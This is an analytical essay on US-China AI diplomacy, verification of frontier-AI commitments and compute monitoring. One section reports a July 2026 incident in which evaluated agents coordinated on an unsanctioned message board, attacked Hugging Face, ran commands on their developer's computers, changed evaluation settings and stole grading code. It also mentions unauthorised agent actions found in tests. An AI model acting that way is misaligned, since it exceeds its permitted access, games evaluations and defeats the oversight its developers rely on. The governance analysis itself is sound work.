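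Xiao advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before their talks, but the American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

Xiao also criticises Beijing for not having published an agenda or specific aims for the dialogue by September. This left the United States to shape most of the discussion. The lack of stated aims also makes it hard to know whether Beijing rejects compute monitoring or is waiting for a better offer.

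### What specialists in both countries propose

Researchers have gone much further than their governments. The most direct collaboration is the Safe AI Forum paper of 24 November by Shih and colleagues, which examines how the United States and China could verify commitments on frontier AI. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western scholars, and none of its proposals is official policy.

Shih and colleagues first turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. "AI remains under human control" is hard to verify because the two governments could disagree about what it means. A promise to announce every training run above 10^26 operations is much easier to verify, since any unannounced run above that threshold would clearly break it. The paper then discusses verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure. Compute monitoring belongs mainly to the infrastructure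 approach, which the paper presents as a complement to the other two. Shih and colleagues also want research on verification tools that both countries can trust, and say that practical arrangements would need to involve public authorities and industry.

Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, makes a similar case from Tsinghua. Dong disagrees with the common view that the two countries should rebuild trust before they cooperate. Cold War rivals used satellites, earthquake sensors and inspections because they did not trust each other. Dong wants AI developers to rely on tests that outsiders can repeat, tamper-evident records of what a model did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about its weights or data.

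Dong supports verification but objects to who sets the rules. American institutions largely write the standards for American models, and Dong argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect some companies and justify export controls. Dong therefore wants verification to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. In the newsletter post on the May dialogue, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai likewise says that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

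This fits Cankaya's cable taps, which would use devices from both countries. But Dong does not propose counting chips or limiting training, and the article is mainly about testing models and recording their behaviour. It is therefore evidence that Chinese scholars can publicly support verification, but weak evidence that they would support compute monitoring.

American specialists disagree about how much to attempt. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms-control deal, and would exclude export controls from the talks. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends regular meetings modelled on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. A more ambitious commentary in War on the Rocks calls monitoring training compute the most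 straightforward of the verifiable limits on advanced AI.

The official plans of September and November are closest to the modest proposals. Xiao had also called in May for a way to communicate about AI incidents, before either government announced one. The idea was easy to adopt because experts in both countries had recommended it and it didn't require either side to open a data centre to inspection.

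### Would a crisis change their minds?

Chatham House expects serious and lasting AI governance to emerge only in response to a crisis, if at all. Governments would act once the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighed the burden of coordinating. Until then, Chatham House argues, Washington has no reason to accept international limits on its AI companies, because it could regulate them itself if it wanted to.

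Chatham House wrote this before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of many agents, which it believed it had isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation scored them. On 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

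OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Another warning came in August when, according to Dong, Britain's AI Security Institute described 19 unauthorised actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models in controlled tests, though these caused no known harm.

The attack cannot have been the original reason for the US-China dialogue, because the leaders had agreed to it in May. The later timing does appear to fit the crisis argument. Asia Times says that on 21 July Reuters reported plans for the dialogue, and that Trump confirmed them two days later.

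The Hugging Face attack may have had more influence on the incident channel, which Washington proposed in September. *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, connects the channel to a series of cyberattacks by American models on systems in the United States and Mexico. The timing fits, but neither government's September text on AI mentions the Hugging Face attack. The article adds that the developers took a long time to notice these cyberattacks. A channel can't help with that, because a government can't report an incident that its own companies haven't discovered.

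In the United States, the attack has led to more scrutiny of OpenAI. The company let in outside evaluators, and California sued it in November, alleging inadequate safeguards. In the September and November texts, neither Washington nor Beijing offered to let the other monitor its data centres. Four months after the attack, the clearest diplomatic result was a plan to communicate, which might have come about even without the attack.

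The July attack only partly tests Chatham House's argument. It did not kill anyone or cause a confrontation between the two countries, so doing nothing probably still looked low-risk. According to Xiao, an open Chinese model made by Z.ai even helped to contain the attack. A disaster that killed thousands of people could have a very different effect.

The type of crisis would matter as well as its size. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test at a company whose existence and computers were already known. Counting chips would have revealed nothing unusual, and a cap on training would have made no difference if the model was below it. The natural responses were better containment and closer domestic supervision. Governments would have a stronger reason to monitor compute if a model from a secret training run caused the damage.

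A crisis could also make cooperation harder. Xiao warns that one government might mistake a technical failure in the other's AI for a deliberate attack and retaliate before learning the truth. The government responsible might then hide its records to avoid blame.

After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline within eight months and signed the partial nuclear test ban soon afterwards, but the ban involved no inspections. If the closest approach to nuclear war did not persuade the Soviet Union to admit American inspectors, an AI accident might not persuade China to admit them. Even frightened governments would need monitoring equipment that works, which Harack and colleagues expected to take five years of serious effort to develop.

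### A pact that needs no trust

The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises, in the rest of its title, against counting them out. This fairly describes the position before the September meeting, and the results since then leave the question open. The two leaders have agreed to more than they had in January, but they have not agreed to slow anything down.

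Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact for governments that still distrust each other. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks that negotiating a permanent speed limit for AI is unrealistic. The two countries would instead agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. The signs could include:

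- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by themselves
- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations
- sharp improvements in dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power

Under this plan, neither government would have to give up anything until there was evidence of danger, so a president who opposes limits today might accept one that would apply only in an emergency. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and burdensome enough that complying is the better choice.

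Even this pact would need a lot of monitoring. Somebody would have to measure each country's computing to notice an unusual increase. The other signs appear inside laboratories, so detecting them would require even closer access. Although Anthropic had chosen METR, it kept much of this kind of evidence out of METR's published report, and it would probably show a Chinese inspector less.

In the July attack, agents broke into a company's computers to learn how an evaluation scored them. That would probably count as manipulating the evaluation, so under Wagman's pact Washington might have had to tell Beijing and order OpenAI to slow down. The two countries would need to have decided beforehand whether Chinese developers had to slow down too. If only the country with the dangerous model had to stop, the leader would usually stop first, and its rival could catch up.

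### Could Britain offer another route?

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026).

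The United States and China both belong to the G20, and the compact's language on human control is close to Xi's. A multilateral agreement could also suit Beijing, which has been more comfortable with international inspectors than with American ones. The compact's "independent checks" are most relevant to monitoring, since the two governments' own agreements contain nothing comparable. But the phrase could mean anything from outside safety tests, which some companies already allow, to visits to data centres.

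Trump is likely to be the harder leader to persuade, because he opposed global AI rules in Shenzhen eleven days before Burnham's announcement. G20 declarations are not legally binding and normally need every member's agreement, so one government's objection could reduce the checks to a voluntary promise by companies.
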